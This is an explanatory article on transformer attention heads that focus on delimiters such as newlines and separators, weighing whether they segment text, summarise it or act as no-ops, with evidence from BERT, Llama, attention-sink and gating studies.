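# Attention heads that divide text into segments, and whether next-token training produces them

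## Attention, delimiters and what it means to segment a text

Large language models such as GPT and Llama are transformers, neural networks that take in a text as a sequence of short pieces and pass information between those pieces through units called attention heads. Researchers can measure how much each head draws on each piece, which is called the attention weight. In many heads, most of the weight falls on delimiters such as newlines, colons and full stops, which separate parts of a text. Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, proposed that such heads divide the input into local units, and that training a model to predict text encourages this. Other researchers think that these heads are idle, or that a delimiter holds a summary of the text before it. Attention weights alone can't show which explanation is right, so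 researchers also need to know something about what the heads compute.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or newlines. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and a token covers 3.94 characters of English on average, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A newline enters the network the same way a word does, with no flag marking it as a separator, so a model that treats it as one has learned to do so.

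Each token starts out as a vector, a list of 16,384 numbers in the largest Llama 3 model. The network processes these vectors through a series of layers, 126 in that model. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector, so at any depth it is the sum of the token's original embedding and whatever the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The layers have no other channel between them. So if a head in layer 2 detects where sentences end, a head in layer 20 can use this only if the stream still carries that information in a form it can read.

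The heads in a layer run in parallel. The largest Llama 3 model has 128 heads per layer, while the small version of BERT, an older model that much of the early work examined, has 144 in total. A layer is usually described as stacking its heads' results and multiplying the stack by one matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is mathematically the same as letting each head add its own contribution to the stream. It therefore makes sense to ask what a single head does, though several heads may perform one function together.

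### What one head computes

The formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. From every token's vector a head computes three shorter ones, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying with three learned matrices. When token *i* reads from token *j*, the query of *i* and the key of *j* fix how much weight *j* gets, and the value of *j* is what the head passes on:

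$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})},\qquad o_i=W_O\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$$

The dot product of query and key gives a score. Dividing by the square root of *d*, the dimension of the query, keeps the scores from growing as *d* increases. The softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, which gives the attention weight $A_{ij}$. The head adds $o_i$ to the residual stream of token *i* after the matrix $W_O$ maps the weighted average back to the stream's full width.

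Suppose a head can attend to four ordinary words and a newline, with a score of 0 for each word and 3 for the newline. Exponentiating the scores gives 1 for each word and about 20.1 for the newline, or 24.1 in total. Dividing by the total gives the newline a weight of 0.83 and each word a weight of 0.04.

The weights must sum to 1, and they depend only on the differences between scores, so lowering all five scores by ten leaves every weight unchanged. A head whose query matches nothing in the text must therefore still put its weight somewhere. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) considers a task where the model has to act at a trigger token and do nothing elsewhere. It proves that any single-layer softmax model that solves this task almost perfectly must put nearly all its attention on the opening token at every non-trigger position. A model that replaces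 softmax with a function that doesn't normalise the weights solves the same task without concentrating its attention this way.

Some designs let a head give the real tokens almost no total weight. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) tested, in small models, a variant of softmax that adds 1 to the denominator. With all five scores at −10, the total weight would then be about 0.0002. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) describes how each head in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models has a learned extra score that draws weight away from the real tokens. BERT and Llama 3 use neither method.

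A head's output also depends on the value vectors, which an attention map does not show. Suppose, leaving $W_O$ aside, that the four words have values (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1). With the same five weights as before, the output is about (1.67, 0.08) if the newline's value is (2, 0), but only (0, 0.08) if the newline's value is (0, 0). The attention map is identical in both cases. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that if a head gives one token almost all its weight and still adds almost nothing, that token's value vector must be close to zero. Their experiments concern image models, but the algebra is the same for text.

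A newline's value vector also changes with depth, because the head computes it from the newline's residual stream at that layer. In the first layer of Llama 3, every newline has the same value vector, whatever text surrounds it. Twenty layers later, other heads may have added a good deal of information about the preceding sentence to that stream, and a head that attends to the newline there could use it.

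### Order, masking and the training task

The formula does not depend on word order. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a positional encoding, a pattern of sines and cosines that differs from one position to the next, to each token's starting vector. Llama 3 instead rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so that the score between two tokens reflects how far apart they are. Neither scheme encodes which sentence a token is in. The word twelve places back may belong to the current sentence or to an earlier one, depending on how long the sentences are. Cho and colleagues start their proposal from this problem, because they doubt that position is enough to separate parts of uncertain length.

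GPT and Llama also use a causal mask, which sets each token's attention scores for all later tokens to minus infinity, making their weights zero. So a word can attend to the newline before its line but not to the one that ends it, and a delimiter can gather information only from what precedes it. The first token is therefore the only one that every other token can attend to.

The mask fits the way these models learn. In next-token training the model gives, at each position, a probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

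$$L=-\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

over a text of *T* tokens. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came. No person marks sentence ends or anything else for the model. Delimiters are among the tokens it has to predict, however, so a model that is poor at guessing where a sentence stops pays for it.

BERT was trained differently from Llama. Devlin and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, chose 15% of the tokens at random and trained the model to recover them from the text on both sides, with no causal mask. In a second task, BERT was given two stretches of text and had to predict whether the second followed the first in the original document. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) describes the special separator token that preprocessing inserts after each stretch. Training never hides this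 token, so BERT never has to predict it, and the second task depends on the division it marks. A newline in Llama's training data, by contrast, is part of what somebody wrote. A finding about BERT's separator may well hold for Llama's newlines, but it would have to be tested there.

### A prompt with its boundaries marked

Cho and colleagues studied in-context learning, in which a model performs a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. For SST-2, a collection of sentences with positive or negative labels, their template runs "sentence:", the text, "sentiment:", the label and a newline. With two invented examples and a third sentence for the model to classify, the prompt looks like this:

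```
sentence{:} a warm and funny film   sentiment{:}*  positive {\n}
sentence{:} the plot goes nowhere   sentiment{:}*  negative {\n}
sentence{:} I would watch it again  sentiment{:}*
```

The braces and asterisks are annotations added to the prompt. Braces enclose the delimiters, the tokens that separate parts of the text, and `\n` stands for a newline. An asterisk marks a forerunner token, Cho and colleagues' term for the token just before a label. The model produces its answer at the last forerunner token. Each forerunner token here is also a delimiter, so heavy attention to one could be related to the end of the review or to the label that comes next.

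A boundary position is the position of the last token in a unit of text, whether or not that token is a delimiter. The newline after "positive" is at a boundary because it ends the first example. If the newlines were deleted, "positive" would be at that boundary instead. The word "film" is also at a boundary, as the last token of the first review. A segment is the text between two boundaries, and the prompt has segments at more than one scale because each example contains a review and a label.

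In these terms, a segmenting head is one whose output later layers can use to determine which segment a token belongs to. Such a head would add something to the residual streams of "plot" and "nowhere" that the two share and that "warm" lacks, and later layers would have to use the difference. Attending to delimiters is not enough. A head could put 0.83 of its weight on the nearest newline from every word in the prompt and still contribute almost nothing, if the newlines' values are near zero. It could also contribute the same vector in the second example as in the third, so later layers could not use it to distinguish them. A head that ignores punctuation would still qualify if it wrote the segment into the residual stream in some other way.

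### Three readings of the same pattern

The segmentation reading is that each token acquires a mark of its segment by attending to delimiters. The summary reading is that a delimiter's residual stream has accumulated information about the text before it, which heads retrieve by attending to the delimiter. The no-op reading is that heads attend to delimiters when they have no useful output to add, because attention there is harmless.

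In computing, a no-op is an instruction that does nothing. Clark and colleagues used the term for cases where a head attends to an uninformative token and so adds almost nothing, and they compared this reading with the summary reading for BERT's separator. Different readings can be true of different heads in one model, or of one head on different inputs. The first two readings also overlap, since a summary of the preceding review might be distinctive enough to show which example a token follows.

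"Attention sink" is a looser term, and authors disagree about what it includes. Broadly, it is a token that receives far more attention than its content seems to warrant. Most often it is the first token of the text, but Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also list full stops and newlines in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies. They define a sink as a token that draws extremely high attention and carries little information. Fesser and colleagues require only the attention. In their definition, a position is a sink for a given set of reading tokens if each of those tokens gives it a weight of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a tolerance that the researcher chooses. The newline with a weight of 0.83 would count at ε = 0.17 if every reading token in the set gave it at least that much. This definition works better for delimiters because it is disputed whether a newline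 carries information, and calling one a sink under the survey's definition would assume that it carries little.

### Two senses of "by-product"

Writers on both sides call what they find a by-product of training, but they mean different things by the term. Clark and colleagues found BERT heads that link verbs to their objects, and called such behaviour a "by-product of self-supervised training". BERT was given no grammar labels, but grammatical information helps it recover missing words. In this sense, a by-product is a skill that training rewards because it lowers the loss, although nobody specified it as a goal.

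Su and colleagues use the word "byproduct" for something else in describing the no-op account. To add almost nothing, a head must push its scores to extremes, which produces very large numbers inside the network "as a byproduct". On this account, the large numbers are a side effect of something that helps prediction, but do not help it themselves.

Cho and colleagues' claim about segmentation fits the first sense. They argue that dividing text into local segments is a crucial step in language modelling, so the training objective gives a model sufficient "motivation" to learn it. They acknowledge that this is an assumption. If attention to delimiters were a by-product only in the second sense, it could be just as common, but their argument would fail.

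Removing the behaviour and checking whether the loss rises is the obvious way to tell the two apart. A rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rest of the network may have come to depend on a side effect during training. Su and colleagues report such a case for the extreme values that accompany sinks. Clipping these values makes a model worse, but replacing them with learned parameters or gates keeps training stable and can improve accuracy.

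## How many heads attend to delimiters

Part of Cho and colleagues' evidence for segmentation comes from attention maps of Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers of 64 heads. They gave the model a prompt and recorded where each head in a layer attends from the last forerunner token, the colon after the final "sentiment". In layer 2, most heads put their weight on newlines and colons. In layer 21, most heads put their weight on the final review and little on the examples before it. Cho and colleagues suggest that later heads use the segment marks left by early ones to stay inside the right review. They were surprised that "more than half of the heads" seemed to be segmenting.

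That figure covers only layer 2. More than half of that layer's 64 heads is at least 33, or 0.6% of the model's 5,120 heads. The maps show only two of the model's 80 layers.

The layer 2 map also shows attention from a single token. To see whether other tokens behave the same way, Cho and colleagues plotted the full map of head 53 and found that tokens throughout the prompt attend to the delimiters before them. They did not publish full maps for the other heads in the layer.

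They also did not state how much weight a head must put on delimiters to count as attending to them. Elsewhere in the same work, they set a threshold for heads that copy information from a forerunner token to the label after it. A head counts as one of these if its attention weight from the label to the forerunner is at least five times what it would be if the head spread its attention evenly over the preceding tokens.

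Counting the heads that attend to delimiters requires a threshold, because delimiters are common in these prompts. The standard prompt has four examples and a final review to classify. If every review is 20 tokens long, the prompt has about 128 tokens, of which ten are colons and four are newlines. A head that spread its attention evenly would put 11% of its weight on those 14 delimiters. A head that put 40% on them would clearly favour them, but most of its weight would still go to other tokens, and it's unclear whether Cho and colleagues would count it.

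A simpler explanation for the layer 21 map is that the head merely prefers recent tokens, since the final review is also the nearest text. One prompt can't rule this out. Shortening the final review to three words would help distinguish the two explanations, because a head that uses the boundary would still stop at the start of the review, while a head with a fixed reach would continue into the previous example. Cho and colleagues rightly present the maps as a preliminary observation.

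### Earlier counts in BERT

Heavy attention to separators was already known from BERT. Clark and colleagues ran the 144-head version of BERT on 1,000 random Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens, each containing two paragraphs and two separators. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separators. If heads spread their attention evenly over 128 tokens, two separators would receive 1.6% of it, so the actual share was over thirty times higher. Heads in early layers attended heavily to the classification token, which opens every BERT input, and heads in the deepest layers attended heavily to full stops and commas. Clark and colleagues favoured the no-op reading, partly because a gradient test suggested that changing the attention to the separator barely changes BERT's output.

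"More than half" is an average share of attention, so it can't be used to work out how many heads put most of their attention on separators. Layers 6 to 10 have 60 heads. If each head put 51% of its attention on separators, all 60 would be above half. If 31 heads put all their attention there and 29 put none, the average would be almost the same, but only 31 heads would be above half. Clark and colleagues did count heads for a different pattern, and found four that put more than half their attention on the previous token and five that put more than half on the next one.

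Another 2019 study, *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues), sorted about 400 attention maps by hand into five types based on their appearance. In a map drawn as a grid with a row for each reading token, a token that all the others attend to appears as a vertical stripe. Of the maps in the sample, 30% were of this vertical type. They came from versions of BERT that had been trained further, or fine-tuned, on particular language tasks. The 30% describes this sample and is not an estimate for all of BERT's heads.

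To get such an estimate, they trained an image classifier on the labels and applied it to as many as 1,000 examples from each task. The classifier had an F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, of 0.86 on the labelled maps. It classified 32% to 61% of maps, depending on the task, as having no regular structure. The vertical type and three others make up the remaining 39% to 68%, so the vertical type could be common or fairly rare.

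Almost all the stripes in Kovaleva and colleagues' maps fell on the classification and separator tokens, although the researchers had expected some to fall on meaningful words, such as nouns, verbs or negations. The classification token dominated in earlier layers and the separator in later ones, as in Clark and colleagues' maps.

Another type, which they called "block", is closer to what Cho and colleagues saw in layer 21. In a block map, tokens attend mainly to their own sentence. But BERT can do this without using the separator because, unlike Llama, it adds a learned vector to every token that marks the token as part of the first or second text.

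### A statistical test for delimiter heads

Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, wanted a single rule for all the roles that researchers had assigned to BERT's heads. For each role they listed the tokens that a head with that role should attend to. For the delimiter role, these are the classification and separator tokens. They then compared the average weight on those tokens with the average weight on all tokens. If an input has *n* tokens and *S* is the set of delimiters among them, the score for reading token *i* is

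$$\beta_i=\frac{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}A_{ij}}{\frac{1}{n}}=\frac{n}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}A_{ij}$$

The denominator is 1/*n* because a head's weights sum to 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1, and one that gives delimiters three times their even share scores 3.

Pande and colleagues calculated scores on 1,000 inputs for each of four tasks, using versions of BERT they had fine-tuned for those tasks. A head counted as a delimiter head if a one-tailed test showed, at the 5% level, that its mean score was above 3. They chose 3 because it is the next whole number above the mean score across all roles, which was about 2.8. They used the test because they found that a few unusual inputs could inflate a plain average.

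On average, 73.43% of heads, or about 106 of the 144, passed the test for attending to delimiters. Many of the same heads also passed the tests for other roles, such as attending to nearby words or to grammatically related ones. In the model for one task, a single head in layer 7 passed the tests for eight of the nine narrower roles. Only 9.37% of heads, on average, had no role.

The threshold is low. An input with two texts has three special tokens, so if it is 128 tokens long, a score of 3 requires only 9/128 of a head's weight, or 7%. A head that gave delimiters 8% on every such input would pass, with the other 92% of its weight on other tokens. The significance test shows only that the mean is reliably above 3. The category is also broader than its name suggests, because it includes the classification token, which stands at the start of the input and does not separate anything.

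### Counts in recent decoder models

In decoder models such as GPT and Llama, delimiter heads are hard to count because the first token draws so much of the attention. Su and colleagues report that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads. If this held for Llama 3 70B, only about 102 of its 5,120 heads would give their largest weight to anything else. The 33 or more heads that Cho and colleagues noticed could be among those 102, or they could also give the first token the largest weight and delimiters most of the rest. "Focus on delimiters" could describe either case.

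The survey lists full stops and newlines as sinks, but one of its rules for finding sinks would rarely identify them. The rule adds up the weight a token receives from every position and calls the token a sink if the total is more than τ times the average, with 1,000 as an example of τ. The weights each token assigns sum to 1, so the average total received is also 1, and with this τ a sink must receive more than 1,000. That is impossible in a text of fewer than 1,000 tokens. In a text of 2,000 tokens, at most one token could receive that much, and in most models it would be the first.

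Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, distinguished the two kinds of sink. Primary sinks form in the same early layer as the first token's sink and last through the network. Secondary sinks appear later, mostly in middle layers, and can fade after a few layers. The researchers fed mathematical reasoning written by one model to models from 11 families, and looked for tokens whose residual stream pointed in nearly the same direction as the first token's, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 (1 means an identical direction).

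Wong and colleagues found that newlines made up 19.87% of the secondary sinks in Qwen3-14B. The digit 1 made up another 13.91%, although a digit does not normally separate parts of a text. They found no secondary sinks in Llama 3.1 8B. These figures count tokens, so they can't be converted into a number of heads. The Llama result still has some bearing on Cho and colleagues' maps. Wong and colleagues did not test the 70B model, but if it behaves like the 8B one, its newlines draw attention without becoming copies of the first token. That would make it harder to dismiss them as more of the same sink.

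*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) has the fullest census so far, covering all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B. Oskin ran the model on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels and sorted each head's attention by the kind of token it fell on. Sinks received 59.8% of all attention, and 84% in layer 2. Oskin counts as sinks the first 64 tokens, all newlines, and any token that takes more than 5% of a passage's attention. The share of the 84% that went to newlines is unknown, so the result may be unrelated to the delimiters in layer 2 of Llama 3 70B. A full stop above the 5% threshold would also count as a sink and be left out of every other category.

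Sentence and paragraph starts received 2.5% of the attention that did not go to sinks, or about 1% of all attention. Function tokens at least 65 tokens back, a group that includes both commas and words such as "the", received another 17.3% of the non-sink attention. Oskin also grouped heads by the category that received the largest share of their non-sink attention. That category was distant content words in 490 heads and the previous token in 214. It was sentence and paragraph starts in at most 43 heads, which is the total for all the less common categories combined.

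Oskin's measurements also suggest that newlines differ from one another. In layer 2, the first newline's residual stream vector was 712 times as long as the median token's, similar to the first token's at 614 times. Later newlines' vectors had ordinary lengths. In a prompt with four newlines, a count that pooled them could be mixing one unusual token with three ordinary ones.

Some heads attend to newlines to help the model track the length of the current line, which has little to do with telling segments apart. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes such heads in the first layer. One of them attends to the newline for roughly the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens. In a simplified version of the mechanism, each new token reduces the newline's share of the attention by a fixed amount. If that amount is 10 percentage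 points, the newline has 70% of the attention after three tokens and 20% after eight, so the head's output reflects how far into the line the model is.

This is not a segmenting head, because its output would be much the same at the third token of every line. It would count as a delimiter head on a map drawn from the third token of a line, but not on one drawn from the tenth. Some heads in Cho and colleagues' layer 2 map, which shows attention from one colon, could also count as delimiter heads only because of the token chosen.

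There seems to be no systematic count of segmenting heads for any current model. The published figures measure other things:

| Source | Model and input | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Llama 3 70B, one prompt | Heads in layer 2 that focus on delimiters, no stated threshold | More than half of 64 |
| Clark and colleagues | BERT, 1,000 Wikipedia passages | Attention to the separator in layers 6 to 10 | Over half |
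| Kovaleva and colleagues | Fine-tuned BERT, about 400 labelled maps | Maps with vertical stripes | 30% |
| Pande and colleagues | Fine-tuned BERT, 1,000 inputs for each of four tasks | Heads with a mean score reliably above 3 | 73.43% |
| Su and colleagues | LLaMA and other models | Heads whose largest weight goes to the first token | 98% |
| Wong and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, mathematical reasoning | Secondary sinks that are newlines | 19.87% |
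| Oskin | Mistral-7B, 100 passages from novels | Attention to sinks of all kinds | 59.8% |

### Why the percentages can't be compared

Even among the figures that do count heads, one could include a head that another excludes. Under Pande and colleagues' rule, a head that puts 30% of its weight on delimiters would score 12.8 in a 128-token BERT input with three special tokens, far above the threshold of 3. In a prompt like Cho and colleagues', with 14 delimiters in 128 tokens, the same head would score 2.7 and fail. It would need 33% of its weight on delimiters to pass there, compared with 7% in the BERT input. Under a rule that requires more than half of a head's weight to be on delimiters, it would fail on both inputs.

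Pande and colleagues found similar disagreement across earlier work on BERT. One group called a head local if its largest weight fell on a neighbouring token in at least 90% of cases, while Kovaleva and colleagues used an image classifier. Two other groups left the special tokens out of their analysis, so they could not have found delimiter heads.

BERT's separator is also in every input, so a head can always put unused attention weight on it, but a long paragraph may not contain a newline. BERT's figures are therefore weak evidence about how many Llama heads attend to newlines.

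Pande and colleagues' 73.43% comes from fine-tuned BERT models, whereas Clark and colleagues studied BERT without fine-tuning. Pande and colleagues also found that fine-tuning lowered the average delimiter score in the last four layers, mainly because heads attended less to the separator. Scores in earlier layers changed little. The same test might therefore find more delimiter heads in the original BERT.

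The total also depends on how a study treats mixed heads. Kovaleva and colleagues put each attention map in exactly one class, with a separate class for maps that combine vertical stripes with attention to neighbouring tokens. Pande and colleagues let a head hold any number of roles. A head that splits its attention between the separator and the previous word is therefore a delimiter head under Pande's scheme but falls outside Kovaleva's plain vertical class. Mixed heads are probably the norm in current models too. Oskin reports that in Mistral-7B, the median head gives only 23% of its non-sink attention to its leading category.

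### What a sound count would require

A better count would fix the list of delimiters in advance and report newlines, colons, full stops and the first token separately. Oskin's measurements suggest that the first newline should also have its own category. The count would cover every head in every layer, across many texts of different kinds and lengths. It would also measure attention from every token, since heads like the one that tracks line length change their behaviour within a line.

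A count would also need to correct for distance. Heads tend to attend more to recent tokens, so a newline five tokens back may get a lot of weight because it is close. When measuring attention to repeated phrases, Oskin corrected for this by dividing the attention on a token by the head's average attention at the same distance. The same ratio for newlines would show whether a head attends to them more than to other tokens at that distance.

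No threshold is obviously right, so researchers would do better to publish the count at several thresholds, or each head's score. If they do pick a threshold or a set of heads, they can check it on texts they didn't use to choose it. Oskin did this for heads that copy from distant text, choosing 16 on half of the novels and repeating the selection on the other half, and 13 of the 16 were chosen both times.

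All of this would count delimiter heads. To count segmenting heads, researchers would also have to test what each head writes to the residual stream and whether later layers use it. Those tests would exclude some delimiter heads, including any that only track line length. A search based on delimiter attention would also miss any head that marks segments in another way. There could therefore be fewer or more segmenting heads than delimiter heads.

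## Whether attention to delimiters carries information

The no-op reading predicts that a model's output will barely change if its heads attend to delimiters a little more or less. The summary reading predicts that a model will do worse if it can't read the delimiters, and that it can manage without some of the words before them. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly on different models, and found some support for each.

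### Early evidence from BERT

Clark and colleagues considered whether BERT's separators summarize the text, then settled on the explanation that attention to them is a no-op. To summarize a paragraph, a separator would have to collect information from the paragraph's words, so heads attending from the separator's position should spread their attention over those words. Instead, these heads put more than 90% of their weight on the two separators. The remaining weight could still bring in some information over twelve layers, but that would be an odd way to build a summary.

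They also measured how sensitive BERT is to this attention. For each attention weight, they computed the gradient of the loss on BERT's hidden-word task, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Attention to the separator becomes heavy in layer 5, and its gradients were very small from that layer on. Making a head there attend somewhat more or less to the separator would barely change BERT's guesses about the hidden words.

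A gradient can be small for more than one reason. Let $f(x_j)=W_O v_j$ be the vector that token *j* offers to a head's output before the attention weight scales it. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i}\cdot f(x_j)$$

The gradient is small if $f(x_j)$ is short, or if $f(x_j)$ is long but points in a direction that hardly affects the loss.

The gradient test measures the effect of a small change in one attention weight, so it doesn't show what would happen if a head lost access to the separator altogether. Clark and colleagues also used only the loss on hidden words, so the test would miss any head that uses the separator for BERT's other training task, which depends on the division between the two texts.

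In head 10 of layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to the correct verb 86.8% of the time, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator. Clark and colleagues speculated from this that heads attend to the separator when their usual function doesn't apply.

### Weighing attention by vector length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, tested the no-op more directly. They measured the length of the vector that each token adds to a head's output, which is the attention weight multiplied by the length of the transformed value vector:

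$$\lVert A_{ij}\,f(x_j)\rVert=A_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$$

Suppose a head gives a separator a weight of 0.9 and a verb a weight of 0.1. If the separator's vector has length 1 and the verb's has length 12, the separator contributes 0.9 and the verb contributes 1.2. An attention map would show the head attending mostly to the separator, although the verb adds more to the output. These lengths are extreme but possible, since they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66 in the BERT head where they varied most.

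Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 of the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used. Special tokens and punctuation again received heavy attention, but their contributions were generally small. Separators that received more attention tended to have shorter vectors (rank correlation −0.69), so attention weight and vector length tended to cancel out. This supports the no-op reading of the separator and suggests why the gradients were so small.

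The evidence is weaker for ordinary punctuation, which is closer to a newline in Llama's training data. The correlation was only −0.25 for full stops and commas, compared with −0.06 for words and other tokens.

Delimiters may also have short vectors mainly because they are common tokens. Across BERT's vocabulary, a token's frequency rank correlated with its vector length at 0.75, so rarer tokens tended to have longer vectors. The full stop and the comma are the second and third most frequent tokens in BERT's training data, and the separator ranks 28th out of about 30,000. Kobayashi and colleagues concluded that BERT reduces the influence of frequent words by shortening their vectors, which would explain the short vector for "the" as well as the one for the full stop.

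The length of the vector a head adds is also a poor measure of the information it carries. A head can mark which of two texts a word belongs to by shifting the word's residual stream one way or the other along a single direction, and later layers could read even a small shift if little else used that direction. A small contribution therefore makes a summary of a whole paragraph unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a segment mark.

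### Why heads have attention to spare

In BERT, the separator token receives attention that would not be useful elsewhere, and in GPT and Llama the first token seems to play the same role. A common explanation is that surplus attention builds up on the first token because softmax weights must sum to 1. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe this explanation and credit it to Xiao, Sun, Gu and their colleagues. There are two accounts of what the surplus attention does.

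One account treats the sink as an implicit bias, where a bias is a fixed vector that a layer adds regardless of the input. If every token gives the first token about the same attention weight, and the first token's value vector is always the same, the head adds roughly the same vector everywhere. Later layers may come to depend on that vector, so it need not be close to zero.

In the other account, heads switch off on some inputs. A head attends to the kind of token it responds to when one is present. Otherwise it attends to a sink, a token with a short value vector, and adds almost nothing. BERT's verb-finding head behaves this way. A head's average share of attention on the sink can't show whether it switches off, because an average of 50% could mean half the weight at every token or all the weight at every second token.

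The bias and off-switch accounts both fit the first token better than they fit a newline in the middle of a text. Under a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself. If every text opens with the same start marker, that marker's residual stream is identical in every text and carries no information about the text that follows. A newline's residual stream can depend on everything before it. So even a proof that attention to the first token is a bias or an off switch would not show that the same is true of attention to newlines.

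### Giving heads another way to output nothing

If heads attend to the first token because they can't otherwise stay silent, the sink should shrink once they have another way to do so. Qiu and colleagues gave them one by adding a gate. For each token, the model computes gate values between 0 and 1 from the residual stream and multiplies the head's output by them before applying $W_O$:

$$o_i' = W_O\Big(g_i\odot\sum_j A_{ij}v_j\Big),\qquad g_i=\sigma(W_\theta x_i)$$

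Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. When the gate is near 0, the head adds almost nothing, whichever tokens it attends to.

Qiu and colleagues trained models of 1.7 billion and 15 billion parameters with and without gates. Gates reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% on average, and from 83% to 4% in layer 21. They also improved prediction. After training on 400 billion tokens, the 15-billion-parameter model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 5.761 with gates and 6.026 without them. A model of this kind evidently doesn't need the sink to predict well.

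The gate works best when each head has its own. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) points to a variant in Qiu and colleagues' experiments in which all heads shared their gate values and first-token attention stayed at 30.1%. A shared gate can't switch off one head while leaving the others on, so this result fits the switching-off account well.

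These percentages cover only the first token. Researchers would need to measure attention to newlines and full stops in the same pairs of models to learn about delimiters. Gating freed most of the first token's share, so the attention left for all other tokens rose from 53.3% to 95.2%. Suppose newlines held 5% of all attention before gating. They would hold 8.9% afterward if their share of the attention outside the first token stayed the same. A fall would suggest that heads had been using newlines to get rid of spare attention. If newlines reached 8.9% or more, heads would probably be getting information from them, although the two models were trained separately and could differ in other ways.

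Rizwan and colleagues tried gating on a much smaller scale and couldn't reproduce the effect. Their models had about a million parameters and trained for 1,500 steps on artificial sequences, each with a few key–value pairs scattered among filler symbols and a question at the end. The first token received 31.6% of attention without a gate and 26.1% with one. That drop is much smaller than the variation between three runs of the ungated model, which gave 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%. The gates had hardly learned to close, with an average value of 0.686, compared with 0.116 in Qiu and colleagues' model.

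A second experiment by Rizwan and colleagues is more useful here because it changed the training task but not the network. The first token received 31.6% of attention when the loss covered the model's prediction at every position, and 4.9% when it covered only the final answer. Accuracy was about the same, at 32.0% and 33.3%. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the attention sink comes from having to predict at every position, including many where a head has nothing useful to attend to.

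That would mean next-token training produces the sink, but not that the sink is useful for the task. But neither model learned the task well, since picking any value in the sequence without using the question would score 25%. The measure of the sink also covers only the first position, so it can't show whether the same pressure causes attention to delimiters.

### Keeping only the separators in memory

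The best-known support for the summary reading comes from a method for saving memory. When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. In *SepLLM*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) noticed that Llama 3 attends heavily to separators and guessed that these tokens hold condensed versions of the text between them. If so, a model could discard the keys and values of most other tokens.

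Chen and colleagues let each token attend only to the first few tokens of the text, its nearest neighbours and every separator, including commas, full stops, colons and newlines. They applied this restriction to Llama 3 8B Instruct, which is trained to follow instructions, without retraining it. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with eight worked examples in the prompt, and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, with five. They also tried two alternatives that used a similar amount of memory. One kept more neighbours instead of distant separators, and the other kept every fourth token instead of the separators.

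| Tokens kept, besides the first three | Memory used, GSM8K / MMLU | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% / 100% | 77.8% | 65.7% |
| Separators and 256 neighbours | 47.4% / 44.6% | 77.2% | 64.7% |
| 380 neighbours | 47.5% / 52.5% | about 71% | 63.4% |
| Every fourth token and 256 neighbours | 49.1% / 53.3% | 72.7% | 62.9% |

With separators, the model lost less than a point on GSM8K while using less than half the memory, whereas both alternatives lost at least five points. The comparison with every fourth token is the most informative, because it shows that separators are more useful than the same number of tokens chosen without regard to the text. In another test, Chen and colleagues kept only two kinds of separator, and accuracy on GSM8K was 70.7%. Keeping two more kinds raised it to 76.7% while using only another 1.5% of the full memory.

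So the separators in an ordinary Llama model hold something useful, but it may not be a summary of the text before them. The problem that Chen and colleagues used for their attention maps is 31 words long. A problem of that length fits within 256 tokens together with its solution, so the model could still attend to the whole problem directly. The text it could access only through separators was mostly the eight worked examples. It might benefit from those using only their layout, such as where each solution starts and how it is set out. Separators that only marked structure would be enough for that, so the result fits the segmentation and summary readings equally well.

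Chen and colleagues also hid a sentence in a long text and asked the model to find it. The model succeeded in most cases. They argue that the separators must have preserved the sentence, since the model had discarded the sentence's other tokens. But for this test they let the model keep full attention in some layers (the first two and last two in Llama), where it could attend directly to the hidden sentence.

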